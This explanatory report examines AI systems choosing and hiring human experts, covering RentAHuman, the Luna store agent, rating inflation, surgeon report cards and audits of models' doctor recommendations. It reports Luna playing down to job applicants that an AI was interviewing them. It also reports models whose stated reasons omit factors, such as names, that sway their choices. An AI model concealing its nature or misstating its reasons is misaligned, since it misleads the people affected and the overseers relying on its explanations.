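# When AI systems choose which human experts to trust and hire

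## How AI systems come to choose human experts

AI systems now help decide whom people consult and whom companies hire. Chatbots recommend doctors and lawyers by name, recruitment software sorts job applications, and a few AI systems hire and pay people themselves. For example, Andon Labs, a startup that studies how AI systems behave when they run real businesses, leased a shop in San Francisco and handed it to Luna, a system running on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna also got $100,000, a company card and internet access, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. When the shop needed painters, Luna found some on the review site Yelp, sent an enquiry, gave them instructions by phone and paid them after the job, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*.

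Luna is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as searching, messaging, booking and paying, rather than only answering questions. A selector is whoever or whatever decides which expert to consult or hire. Luna was the selector for the painters, a role that a shopkeeper with a phone book would have filled a generation ago. An expert, in this report, is a person whom others consult or pay for skill or judgement, including surgeons, tax lawyers and house painters. An overseer is an expert whose job is to check, approve, grade or stop the work of an AI system.

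### How much the machine decides

In the lightest form of delegation, the AI system only suggests experts. For example, someone asks a chatbot for a good employment lawyer nearby, gets a few names and calls one. The person still decides, but a lawyer the chatbot leaves out is unlikely to get a call.

Shortlisting goes further, because software passes on only some of the hundreds of applications an employer receives, and the person choosing among them may not look at the rest. *From Hire to Fire*, an article from the University of Miami's business law review, describes Mobley v. Workday, in which a man over forty sued a human resources platform after he sent more than a hundred applications through systems that run on its software and was rejected every time. He alleged that the screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. The court let the claim go forward as a nationwide collective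 action, which does not settle whether he is right. The case illustrates how applications that look separate to the applicant can all pass through one company's software.

Under full delegation, the agent picks, books and pays the expert without any human decision along the way. Luna's hiring of painters is an example. In practice the categories overlap, because a person who always calls the first name on a chatbot's list has handed over about as much of the choice as Andon Labs did.

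### The steps of a choice

An agent has to find candidates before it can compare them. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (Becher, 2026) describes how this works on RentAHuman, a marketplace built for AI agents to hire people. A developer connects an agent to the site through a software interface, and the agent scans a directory of people by location and hourly rate. The search cannot find anyone outside the directory. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* recounts how its writer, an Iranian lawyer, signed up from Iran and learned during registration that paid tasks were not available there. In another failure at this step, Luna picked a painter in Afghanistan for the San Francisco storefront, apparently because of Yelp's location menu. Because jobs can only go to people the search returns, work can start to become concentrated before any ranking takes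 place.

Next the agent reads what it can about each candidate. Ideally it would find a track record, which is evidence of how a person's past work turned out, rather than titles, fame or self-description. A machine-readable track record is such evidence, or a stand-in for it, in a form that software can fetch and compare, such as ratings, outcome statistics, publications or scored forecasts. Often the agent has only reputation signals, which are visible items that a selector treats as evidence of quality whether or not they are accurate. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) describes worker profiles on RentAHuman that include identity badges, skills, location, hourly rate and a cryptocurrency wallet address. None of these items shows how an earlier job went. Workers list their own skills, and a verified account cost $9.99 a month in March. This step can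 be gamed, because anyone who learns which signals the software reads can improve them without improving their work.

The AI system then ranks the experts. A person who asks five friends for a dentist may well get five answers, but a million people who ask the same model may get much the same answer, and that dentist cannot treat them all. When many selectors rely on the same or similar models, a condition known as monoculture, they make the same choices and mistakes. This argument rests on how ranking works, and only measurement can show how far it holds in practice.

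The agent can message one person directly or, if no candidate stands out, post a task (which the site calls a "bounty") and wait for people to apply. Mehta and Deshkumar collected 303 bounties in February 2026. The poster's type was listed as "human" on 300 of them, including all 99 that had arrived through software channels, so workers could not reliably tell whether a person or a program was employing them.

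RentAHuman holds the payment in escrow until the client approves proof of the work. Proof matters a great deal because neither software nor a distant human client can go and look. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) reports an audit of 779 listings from the end of May, in which 37.1% included a request for a photo and 30.9% a request for something that identified the worker. An errand is simple enough to prove, because the parcel either arrived or didn't. A professional opinion leaves nothing to photograph, and whoever approves the payment may just dislike the opinion, so this is where the expert's independence first comes under pressure.

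The last step is a rating or other record of how the job went, which informs the next choice. People who got early jobs collect the ratings that win later ones, so the work can become more concentrated. The pool of experts can also become less independent. If the selector stops hiring experts who give unwelcome judgements, the pool becomes more agreeable even if nobody changes their behaviour (a selection effect). The same can happen if experts soften their judgements to get another job (an incentive effect).

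Feedback can mislead a selector even when nobody manipulates it. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) reports an experiment by researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago. Language models assigned candidates from four invented ethnic groups to jobs and were told after each choice whether the hire had succeeded. Although all the candidates were equally likely to succeed, the models formed group stereotypes from the results, and were more prone to do so than people who had done the same task.

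### RentAHuman

Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman on 1 February 2026. Within two weeks the site reported 539,000 registered workers. A lawyer writing in JURIST later gave a figure of more than 776,000, and the site's front page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles. These are the company's own figures, and creating a profile is free.

The number of paid jobs never caught up with the number of workers. In March, Becher reported about 590,000 workers and 11,300 active bounties, or roughly fifty workers per bounty. Tani put the number of completed jobs at about 5,500, fewer than one for every hundred workers.

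On the day Mehta and Deshkumar collected their data, the homepage advertised 12,049 bounties, while the site's public interface returned 303. The homepage figure seems to be the number of places for workers, since a single request for social media engagement can offer 500 of them. The 303 bounties had drawn 50,953 applications. Mehta and Deshkumar also report that 295 bounties were filled, but their breakdown only makes sense if these were places. If so, about one place in forty had been filled.

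Reporters who tried the site had the experience you would expect from these numbers. The WIRED journalist Reece Rogers offered his services and earned nothing, according to his account in Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). No agent contacted him even at $5 an hour, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He applied to listen to a podcast and tweet about it for $10 but got no reply. An agent called Adi did offer him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of an AI startup, and when he hesitated, it sent ten messages in 24 hours. One of the two security researchers also followed an Instagram page for a task and sent a screenshot as proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid.

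It is also unclear how often AI agents do the hiring. In October 2026, someone earned $70 by standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job", but the offer came from Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist who wanted to test the platform. Liteplo said that most listings come from humans who run or use agents (Pérez Colomé, 2026, *Hire a human*). Consistent with this, 676 of the 779 listings in YeckehZaare's audit were labeled "human". Another 72 were labeled as coming from an agent or bot, and those came from only 20 account names. More than half of the 779 listings were already cancelled.

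In Mehta and Deshkumar's February sample, 32.7% of bounties came through software channels, which suggests a larger role for software. But people can use those channels too, and the labels are unreliable, since 99 entries labelled "human" were posted through software. Neither study can show how many hires an agent made alone.

Most of this work is not expert work. Futurism described holding signs in public as the site's go-to gig, closer to guerrilla marketing than to a labour market. Liteplo says the jobs are basic because the company is concentrating on tasks anyone can do, though he also mentions photography, security audits and software testing. Y Combinator's company profile, *RentAHuman*, lists a team of three and trials that include data collection for robotics firms and an AI-managed laundromat. The site does show that the software for full delegation exists. An agent can search,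 book, check the proof and release the money, and the same software would work for radiologists if they signed up.

### Andon Market

Luna's shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 and needed staff for the physical work. Luna advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. NBC News reported that Luna led the entire hiring process. Most accounts report two hires, but Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* reports three. The difference may be due to part-time staff, since the Pirate Wires interviewee works part-time and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, counts two full-time workers.

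Applicants did not always know that an AI system was interviewing them. According to Andon Labs, as quoted by Good Morning America, Luna disclosed this "when directly asked, but didn't always lead with it". Luna's stated reason for playing it down in the job listing was that disclosure would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Felix Johnson, one of the people Luna hired, told reporters he had been wary because of AI scams in recruitment.

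Andon Labs staff still approve Luna's significant purchases, as Moneywise notes, and the lab legally employs everyone who works in the shop and guarantees their pay. In its launch post, the lab promised that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, therefore overstated Luna's independence when he said that it has "full autonomy" apart from the lease.

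The first dismissal, in August, followed the same pattern. A worker had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but did not apply it until people at the lab told it to look up the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed and carried out the decision. From these reports, it seems that Luna chose people largely by itself but dismissed no one without human involvement. Andon Labs also runs a café in Sweden where, according to Lichtenberg, an agent screened the résumés, held the interviews and made the offer to hire a barista. Both businesses are experiments by a company that wants to find out where agents fail, so they show that an agent can hire but provide little evidence of how common this is.

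### The case for letting machines choose

A machine can compare more candidates than a person can. One bounty in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample drew 7,815 applications. Reading them at one a minute would take a person more than three weeks of full-time work, which nobody does for a small job. People instead ask around, or stop reading once they find someone acceptable. Asking around puts newcomers with good results but no contacts in the trade at a disadvantage. Software can choose candidates without relying on introductions. Luna had no contacts in San Francisco and found its staff through a public advertisement and a phone call.

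However, the advantage depends on what the AI system compares. An agent can sort thousands of people by distance and hourly rate, but this doesn't show which of them are good at their work.

### Serving the user and checking the machine

The painters, the barista and the lawyer a chatbot names all serve a user. The user wants a wall painted or a claim defended, and an AI system that works as intended aims for the same result when it selects someone. If it chooses badly, the user gets a bad lawyer and may well find out.

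An overseer, such as a doctor who grades a chatbot's medical answers or an auditor who can stop an agent's payments, must sometimes rule against the system to do the job. Some people already do similar work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes laid-off professionals, writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees who earn money training the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, work that can include grading answers. Where an AI system also does the recruiting, it helps choose the people who judge it. Its approval is less reliable evidence of good work from an overseer than from a painter, because an overseer may have gained that approval by missing a problem.

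The skilled tasks that Liteplo mentions include security audits and software testing. When an agent hires a tester to try out the agent's own code, the tester is serving a client and checking an AI system in the same paid job.

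## What a machine-readable track record measures and misses

An AI agent looking for a painter or someone to test its own code can compare only what people have recorded in a form it can retrieve. Most of this material is outcome statistics, scored forecasts, credentials, client ratings and citation counts. The first two show how past work turned out. Selectors use the other three as substitutes because results are hard to get.

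| Kind of record | Who writes it | Who can check it | How closely it follows quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Schools and licensing bodies | Anyone, where the issuer keeps a public register | Separates qualified people from unqualified ones, but not good from average |
| Client ratings | Clients | The platform can confirm that the job took place, but hardly anyone can check the score | Follows satisfaction, and quality only where clients can judge it |
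| Outcome statistics | Usually the expert's own hospital or firm | Auditors with access to the case files | Closely, given enough cases and a fair allowance for their difficulty |
| Publications and citations | The expert, then later authors | Anyone with a database of papers | Follows attention from other researchers |
| Scored forecasts | The forecaster, with scores from an organiser | Anyone, once the outcome is known | Closely, for questions of the same type |

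Nearly every doctor an agent might recommend has a licence, so a licence can rule out unqualified people but doesn't help much in choosing among the rest. Citation counts vary a lot from person to person, but they measure how much other researchers use or dispute someone's papers, and a surgeon whose papers are widely cited may be mediocre at operating.

Client ratings measure more than the quality of the work. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large online labour market where employers score workers on six criteria. Skills and quality of work count for 20% each. Availability, keeping to schedule, communication and cooperation count for 15% each, so 60% of the score depends on whether the worker was reachable, punctual and easy to deal with. Clients can judge those things, but they are much worse placed to judge whether their tax adviser read the law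 correctly, at least until the tax office examines the return.

Outcome statistics usually come from the people whose work they describe, so somebody else has to check them. From 2002, Massachusetts required its 14 nonfederal heart surgery programmes to report their results, and *Mandatory public reporting of cardiac surgery outcomes* (Shahian, Torchiana and colleagues, 2019) describes the checks. Hospital staff filled in the forms, then surgeons and data managers from all 14 programmes reviewed codes that make a patient look riskier, such as shock or emergency surgery. In a typical year they reviewed around 450 of these codes and changed about 80. They also reviewed operations coded as a heart bypass plus another procedure, a label that kept them out of the published figures, and reclassified between a third and two thirds of them as plain bypasses, depending on the year. Many of the errors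 may have been honest. An agent that downloads success rates for lawyers or accountants is unlikely to get figures that anyone has checked this thoroughly.

### The case for track records

Without records, clients have to trust the profession to police itself, and sometimes it doesn't. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) cites the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England, where concerns about deaths in children's heart surgery went unaddressed for years. Publishing results may also push experts to improve. New York began to collect and publish bypass surgery results between 1989 and 1992. Over that period, the death rate after bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell from 4.17% to 2.45%, and both good and bad hospitals improved.

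Most experts outside surgery have no published results. A pundit who makes a bold, wrong prediction can simply make another. *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals from the research group Forethought, includes a remedy called reliability tracking, in which a browser tool would rate public figures on their past statements.

The software would collect a person's public statements in a database, sample specific claims, date them, and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would score factual claims against primary sources, predictions against what happened, and promises against what the person did and when. The software would combine the scores into a rating for each type of claim. It could also break the results down by topic, which might show that an executive is reliable about chips but always promises products too early. Users could see the individual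 judgements behind a rating and adjust the method.

Forethought considers this more or less feasible already and mentions early prototypes. It estimates that a model would need thousands of tokens (the word fragments that AI companies bill for) to evaluate one claim, and that a meaningful record needs between hundreds and tens of thousands of claims. It estimates the total cost at between cents and hundreds of dollars per person. The low end looks optimistic, because elsewhere in the piece Forethought gives a price of one to ten cents per 1,000 tokens from a high-quality model. At that price, evaluating 300 claims at 3,000 tokens each would cost $9 to $90. That is a lot for a casual reader but very little for a company about to hire a consultant, and many users could share one assessment.

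The proposal also lists its weak points. Many claims are vague, and the suggested fix is to average over the plausible readings. In controversial fields, users might have to name the sources they trust. People could game the rating by making only safe, boring claims or by deleting predictions that turned out wrong, so the tool would also track who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. People with bad ratings might sue.

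The tool covers only public statements, which is a bigger limitation for hiring. A pundit's work consists of public statements, but a surgeon or tax lawyer says most of what matters in private, to one patient or client at a time.

### Whether past accuracy predicts later accuracy

A track record is useful to a selector only if people who did well before tend to do well again. The cleanest evidence comes from forecasting tournaments, in which participants give probabilities for future events and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and someone who gave it 60% scores 0.16.

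*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 world events during a two-year forecasting tournament. Accuracy depended partly on skill, and past performance predicted future performance. The Good Judgment Project, the research team that won the tournament, moved its best forecasters into elite teams each year. They stayed accurate two years in a row, though their results would have fallen back towards the average if they had only been lucky. They also had better colleagues on the elite teams, so individual skill doesn't fully explain their continued accuracy.

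*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) used a different tournament and again found that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2023) calls past accuracy the best predictor of future accuracy, ahead of domain knowledge and reasoning ability.

A track record also does better than judging people by how well they explain themselves. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model score the written explanations for about 55,000 forecasts on sixty patterns of reasoning, such as using base rates or oversimplifying. These scores correlated at 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season. The previous year's accuracy predicted this even better, although the explanation was the better guide for a single forecast. Human raters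 did worse than the model, especially on single forecasts, where their ratings correlated with accuracy at only 0.07. They seem to have been impressed by length. Their average rating correlated at 0.62 with the square root of word count, even though forecasts with longer explanations were no more accurate.

A selector could therefore learn something about newcomers who have no record by reading how they reason, though this method was better at identifying weak forecasters than the best ones. The selector could also give them a test. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes one from the Forecasting Research Institute that predicts more than 60% of the variation in forecasting performance in other settings.

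Applying findings about forecasters to other experts takes some inference. Tournament questions have clear answers within weeks or months, and many people answer the same ones, so forecasters can be compared very fairly. Karvetski and colleagues compare each forecast with the median of eleven earlier forecasts on the same question, so nobody gains much by picking easy questions. By contrast, a will may not be challenged until thirty years after a lawyer drafted it, and no other lawyer drafted the same will to compare it with.

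### Small samples

Suppose an agent is choosing between two accountants. One averages 4.9 stars from 12 reviews and the other 4.7 stars from 400. Sorting by stars ranks the first higher, but an accountant can easily get 12 happy clients by luck.

The standard remedy is shrinkage, which pulls every average towards the average of the whole group, more strongly when there are fewer reviews. If the group average is 4.3 and the agent counts it as 50 reviews, the first accountant scores (50 × 4.3 + 12 × 4.9) ÷ 62, or about 4.42. The second scores (50 × 4.3 + 400 × 4.7) ÷ 450, or about 4.66, and ranks higher.

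The figure of 50 should depend on how noisy reviews are compared with the real differences between accountants. In the simplest model, it is the variance of single reviews around an accountant's true average, divided by the variance of those true averages. If single reviews typically differ from the accountant's true average by a full star, while true averages differ by only about 0.14 stars, the figure is roughly 50. If accountants differed more, fewer reviews would be enough to tell them apart. This caution puts newcomers at a disadvantage, since three perfect reviews give a score of only 4.34.

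The problem is worse in surgery, because deaths are rarer than bad reviews. A surgeon who does 100 operations a year, each with a 2% risk of death, would have no deaths in about one year in seven and four or more in about one year in seven. The surgeon could be near the top of a table one year and near the bottom the next without doing anything differently.

The Massachusetts programme used statistical models that do the shrinkage automatically. It labelled a hospital an outlier only if its rate clearly differed from the state average or from what the other hospitals' data predicted. A committee of surgeons then reviewed the clinical details before the results came out.

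### Case mix

Raw results also mislead because some experts take harder cases. Suppose 2% of one surgeon's patients die when a risk model predicted 1%, and 6% of another's die when the model predicted 9%. The first surgeon has the lower death rate but did worse, because those patients died at twice the predicted rate and the second surgeon's died at two thirds of it. If the average death rate in the state is 3%, multiplying it by these ratios gives adjusted rates of 6% for the first surgeon and 2% for the second.

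Small samples also complicate the comparison. If the first surgeon did 100 operations, a 2% death rate means two deaths instead of the expected one, and an average surgeon would have two or more about a quarter of the time. Over 2,000 operations, the same rate would mean 40 deaths instead of the expected 20, which is very unlikely to be luck.

The adjustment depends on the accuracy of the expected rate, which a model calculates from whatever the forms record. A form may list diabetes without showing how severe it is. As Leivaditis and colleagues note, surgeons at large referral hospitals can look worse than they are, because the model leaves out much of what makes their patients difficult to treat. Surgery is the favourable case, since its risk models draw on decades of work. I know of no one who would make a comparable estimate of how a divorce case will turn out before it starts.

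### Surgeon report cards

Experts can also change their case mix by choosing easier cases. Ernest Codman, a Boston surgeon who campaigned for hospitals to publish their results, raised this concern in 1913. If surgeons think too much about mortality, he asked, "shall we not fail to do desperate operations which we should do?" Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues (2017) quote him at the start of their review of the evidence, *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1*.

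New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for bypass surgery in December 1990 and soon added the names of surgeons. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons why surgeons might then turn away sick patients, even if the death rates are adjusted for risk. First, surgeons can see things about a patient that the adjustment leaves out. Second, a few unlucky deaths can damage a surgeon's reputation much more than a few lucky survivals can improve it, so cautious surgeons avoid the cases where luck matters most. Third, weak surgeons are hard to tell from excellent ones if they stick to fairly healthy patients, because their results with those patients are almost as good.

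To test this, they used records from 1987 to 1994 from Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for the elderly, and compared changes in the two states with changes in the rest of the country. They measured how ill patients had been mainly by hospital spending on them in the year before. After the report cards came in, the severity of illness among bypass patients fell by 3.7% to 5.3% relative to other states. There was no such fall among heart attack patients as a whole, whom hospitals can't easily turn away, so the change seems to come from the choice of whom to operate on.

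The study then followed all the heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. Healthier patients got more bypasses and benefited slightly. Among those who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points (from a base of 9.4%) and repeat heart attacks by about 0.5 points (from 5.5%). The evidence that deaths rose was weaker, with an increase of 0.8 points under one assumption about when the report cards took effect and no significant increase under the other.

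Meanwhile, one-year mortality among patients who did have a bypass fell by about a percentage point. Dranove and colleagues attribute this to the healthier mix of patients. If they are right, the published record improved while care for the sickest got worse, and some of New York's celebrated progress may have come from patient selection that the risk model missed. One benefit they found was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals. They caution that they measured only the first few years and that surgeons may improve over a longer period.

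Shahian and colleagues dispute this measure of illness, calling it idiosyncratic because last year's hospital bill is a rough guide to how dangerous an operation will be. They also cite evidence against risk aversion, the avoidance of high-risk patients. Between 1990 and 1992 the number of high-risk patients who had a bypass in New York rose from 804 to 1,391, much faster than the number of low-risk patients. In California, expected mortality stayed at about 3% after reporting began in 2003, and in north-west England the share of high-risk patients rose from 15.4% to 18.2%. They find risk aversion much better documented in interventional cardiology, where doctors open arteries with catheters, than in heart surgery.

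These replies have a weakness too, because hospitals supply most of the data on how risky their patients are, and more thorough coding raises the expected death rate even if the patients are no sicker. A patient's hospital bill from the previous year is a crude measure of sickness, but surgeons don't produce it. Still, a 73% rise in high-risk operations is hard to reconcile with widespread refusals, since better coding would have to explain a very large part of it.

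Shahian and colleagues found the evidence on risk aversion in Massachusetts "conflicting and inconclusive". Over twelve years, the state's bypass patients were older than the national average and more often diabetic, but less likely to be in shock or to need emergency surgery. Their overall expected mortality was at least as high as elsewhere.

Surgeons say that publishing their patients' outcomes affects whom they are willing to operate on. In a survey that Leivaditis and colleagues cite, 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to take a high-risk bypass patient than an equally risky patient with a torn aorta, whose outcome the state didn't publish. Some surgeons probably avoid some patients as a result, but how many patients this harms is still disputed.

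All this happened even though few patients seem to have used the figures. According to *Public reporting of cardiac surgery performance*, publication has had no substantial effect on referrals or market share. If an AI system looked up death rates every time someone asked for a surgeon, the figures would matter far more and surgeons would presumably have a stronger reason to avoid risky patients, though nobody has measured this yet.

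### Ratings that drift upwards

Ratings can lose their meaning even if every client is real and nobody picks easy jobs. In the labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied, the average score rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, so a score of 4.3 went from well above average to well below it. The share of jobs with a perfect five stars grew from 33% to 85%. Scores also rose in the four other marketplaces for which they had data.

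While public scores were going up, employers' private scores for the same jobs were going down, which suggests that workers had not simply got better. The private scores came from a second question that the platform had started asking employers. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% still gave four stars or more in public.

As another check, the researchers trained a model on early reviews to predict the score from the written comments, then applied it to later ones. The comments had become more positive, but not nearly as much as the scores, and inflation accounted for more than half of the rise in scores over six years. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

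Clients are reluctant to give bad ratings because they hurt the worker, and most people don't like doing that. As scores rise, a middling rating does more damage, so clients become even more reluctant to give one. Quartz's *Good luck leaving your Uber driver less than five stars* mentions a Lyft driver who put up a sign telling passengers that four stars meant "This driver sucks, fire him slowly".

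After ten months, the platform began showing future employers the private scores, averaged in batches so that workers usually couldn't tell which employer had given which score. Employers should then have had little reason to fear an angry worker, yet the scores started rising at once, while the tone of the written comments barely changed. Employers seem to have been protecting the workers' job prospects as well as themselves.

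A rating becomes less informative once it has consequences, which is a problem for AI selectors. Software can correct for some of the drift in scores over time by comparing each score with the average for the same month. But it can't recover differences in quality that clients never recorded, and when 85% of jobs get five stars, most of those differences are missing. An agent that ranks people anyway will sort them by tiny gaps in their scores, or by something other than quality.

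### Work that leaves no record

Some good work never gets into the data. A surgeon who talks a dying patient out of a hopeless operation may spare the whole family an ordeal, but there is no operation to count. A lawyer who persuades a client to drop a bad lawsuit doesn't get a win. Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone who arrives with an illness instead of everyone who has a given operation. That would help for surgeons, because it would include the patients they turned away, whether or not the refusal was justified.

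Prevented errors are harder to capture. When a pharmacist spots a tenfold overdose and corrects it with a phone call, the patient goes home well, and the outcome looks the same as those of hundreds of other patients that week. Counting the errors a pharmacist catches is not a reliable measure either, because one who works with careful doctors has few to catch, and one who wants a high count can query trivial things.

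Correct but unwelcome advice can even make an expert's record look worse. Suppose an engineer warns a dam's owner that it has a 90% chance of failing this winter unless the water level is lowered. The owner reluctantly lowers the water, loses money, and gives the engineer two stars. The dam holds. If software drops the "unless" and records only a 90% chance of failure, the warning gets a Brier score of 0.81, where lower is better. An engineer who had said 50% would have scored 0.25. Forecasting tournaments mostly avoid this problem because participants have little influence over the events they forecast, such as foreign elections.

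People who oversee AI systems are often in the engineer's position. When a reviewer blocks an agent's payment to a fraudulent supplier, the log records only a late payment, because the loss that would have proved the reviewer right never happened.

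## What sways an AI system's choice between people

An agent choosing between several profiles has to weigh different kinds of information, such as one doctor's better ratings against another's lower fees. Language models readily give reasons for their choices, so asking the model is the simplest way to find out what counted, but those reasons often leave out things that affect the outcome.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for details that affect a model's decisions but that the model rarely cites. A language model first reads a few job, loan or university applications and suggests details that might matter, such as the applicant's religion or command of Spanish. The program then writes two versions of many applications, one with the detail and one without, and compares the tested model's decisions. It flags a detail that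 clearly changes decisions but that the tested model cites in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

Claude Sonnet 4 received two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In the hiring test, all seven models had at least one such hidden factor, typically with an effect of 3 to 5 percentage points. All the factors involving gender or race favoured women or Black applicants.

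### Made-up profiles

Looking only at which real people a model recommends doesn't show what swayed it either. Highly rated doctors may also work at bigger hospitals and get more press coverage, and any of these could have led the model to recommend them.

Researchers invent candidates to isolate the effect of a single attribute, such as a rating. They draw each attribute at random, independently of the others, and have the model choose between the resulting profiles thousands of times. Because the ratings are unrelated to the other attributes, any difference in how often the model picks high-rated and low-rated candidates must come from the rating.

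Suppose each choice has five profiles, so the average profile has a 20% chance of being picked. If the model picks profiles with a recent review 22% of the time and profiles with an old one 18% of the time, a recent review raises a profile's chance by 4 percentage points. Statisticians call this the average marginal component effect. It averages over all the other attributes, so a recent review could decide the choice when profiles are closely matched but make no difference when one is much stronger.

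In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who gets emails asking for an article, a dataset or a CV. When the emails came one at a time, the models approved every request. They showed preferences for certain countries and academic ranks only when they could say yes to just one person. Recommending or hiring someone usually means choosing one person over others, so a model that treats people well one at a time may still favour some over others when it has to choose.

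### The physician audit

In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) applied this method to the choice of a family doctor. Each prompt described a patient who was new in town, chronically ill, or uninsured and paying out of pocket. It then listed five invented doctors and asked for a recommendation with a short reason. All the doctors were board-certified, nearby and accepting new patients. Their ratings, reviews, fees, experience and other details varied at random, as did their order and their names, which signalled gender and one of five ethnic groups.

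Seven models each reviewed the same 3,024 sets of five doctors, plus smaller batches that varied details such as the profile format, producing 40,068 responses in total. The table shows the main effects, averaged over the models, compared with the baseline of 20%.

| Change in the profile | Effect on the chance of being picked, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.4 |
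| Rating of 4.3 instead of 3.9 | +8.1 |
| 400 reviews instead of 12 | +8.4 |
| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | +3.8 |
| South Asian name instead of White name | +2.9 |
| Hispanic name instead of White name | +2.8 |
| Video or phone appointments available | +2.8 |
| Female name instead of male name | +2.5 |
| 28 years in practice instead of 8 | +2.1 |
| Practice responds to feedback | +2.1 |
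| Black name instead of White name | +1.3 |
| University hospital instead of independent practice | +0.3 (could be chance) |
| Last in the list instead of first | −6.2 |
| Fee of $140 instead of $90 | −14.5 |
| Fee of $190 instead of $90 | −20.0 |

Ratings and fees mattered far more than anything else. Raising a rating from 4.3 to 4.7 stars added about 23 points, nearly three times as much as raising it from 3.9 to 4.3. A high rating also counted for more when it came from many reviews, so the models partly accounted for sample size. Twenty extra years of experience helped a doctor less than having a review from this week.

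The effect of the fee can be used to put a rough dollar value on the other effects. If a doctor loses 20 points when the fee rises by $100, then a 2.5-point advantage for a female name is worth about as much as a $12.50 discount. Raising the rating from 3.9 to 4.7 stars was worth $157 on average, but $366 for the patient who was new in town and only $47 for the uninsured one. The lower figure for the uninsured patient seems sensible, because someone paying out of pocket has good reason to care about the price.

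The effects of names and list position are harder to defend. The advantages for gender and ethnicity roughly add together, so a Hispanic woman's name was 5.7 points ahead of a White man's. East Asian names did about as well as White ones. Doctors listed second or third did as well as the one listed first, but those listed fourth did 3.3 points worse and those listed fifth did 6.2 points worse, although the order was random. If an assistant reads its candidates from a directory, the directory's sorting could therefore affect which doctor gets the patient.

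The models' explanations would not have revealed any of this. Depending on the model, 57% to 91% of the stated reasons mentioned the rating and 42% to 56% the price. At most 0.03% mentioned gender, 0.03% ethnicity and 4% position. Still, changing a doctor's name from male to female would win that doctor only about one extra recommendation in forty, so the rating and the fee may really explain most individual choices. The pattern shows up only when someone compares thousands of them.

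These figures come mostly from models that few patients use. Six of the seven were small open models, and the other was GPT-4o-mini, from 2024. The audit also failed a check that Gillani and Baig had planned, because different names within the same group, such as those of South Asian women, did not do equally well. Each group had only four first names and four surnames, so part of what looks like a preference for a group may be a preference for a few familiar names.

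The test also covered four of Anthropic's Claude models, including Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but with only 50 choices each and inside a coding tool. Ratings and fees again had the most influence. The Claude models chose poorly rated doctors even less often, picking those with 3.9 stars at most 1% of the time, whereas the figures from the main audit imply about 7%. They also chose women's names somewhat more often than men's.

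One new result was that the Claude models picked doctors with East Asian names 31% to 36% of the time and doctors with White names only 12% to 19% of the time. However, all four models chose from the same 50 sets of doctors. If the doctors with East Asian names happened to have better ratings or lower fees in those sets, all four models would favor them, so the models' agreement is weaker evidence that names swayed the choice than it seems.

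### Real doctors and advisers

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, tested a newer model, gpt-5.6-terra, on real professionals. They asked it for doctors, hospitals, nursing homes and financial advisory firms in the 100 largest metropolitan areas of the United States, once with web search and once without. Then they looked up every name in official registries. This design can show whether the recommended people and firms are any good, but it can't separate the effect of a rating from that of a name.

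Only 10.8% of the doctors the model recommended without search matched a clinician in the right city, compared with 63.9% with search. The true shares are somewhat higher because the check missed doctors who practise in the suburbs, but most of the doctors the model named from memory did not practise in or near the city.

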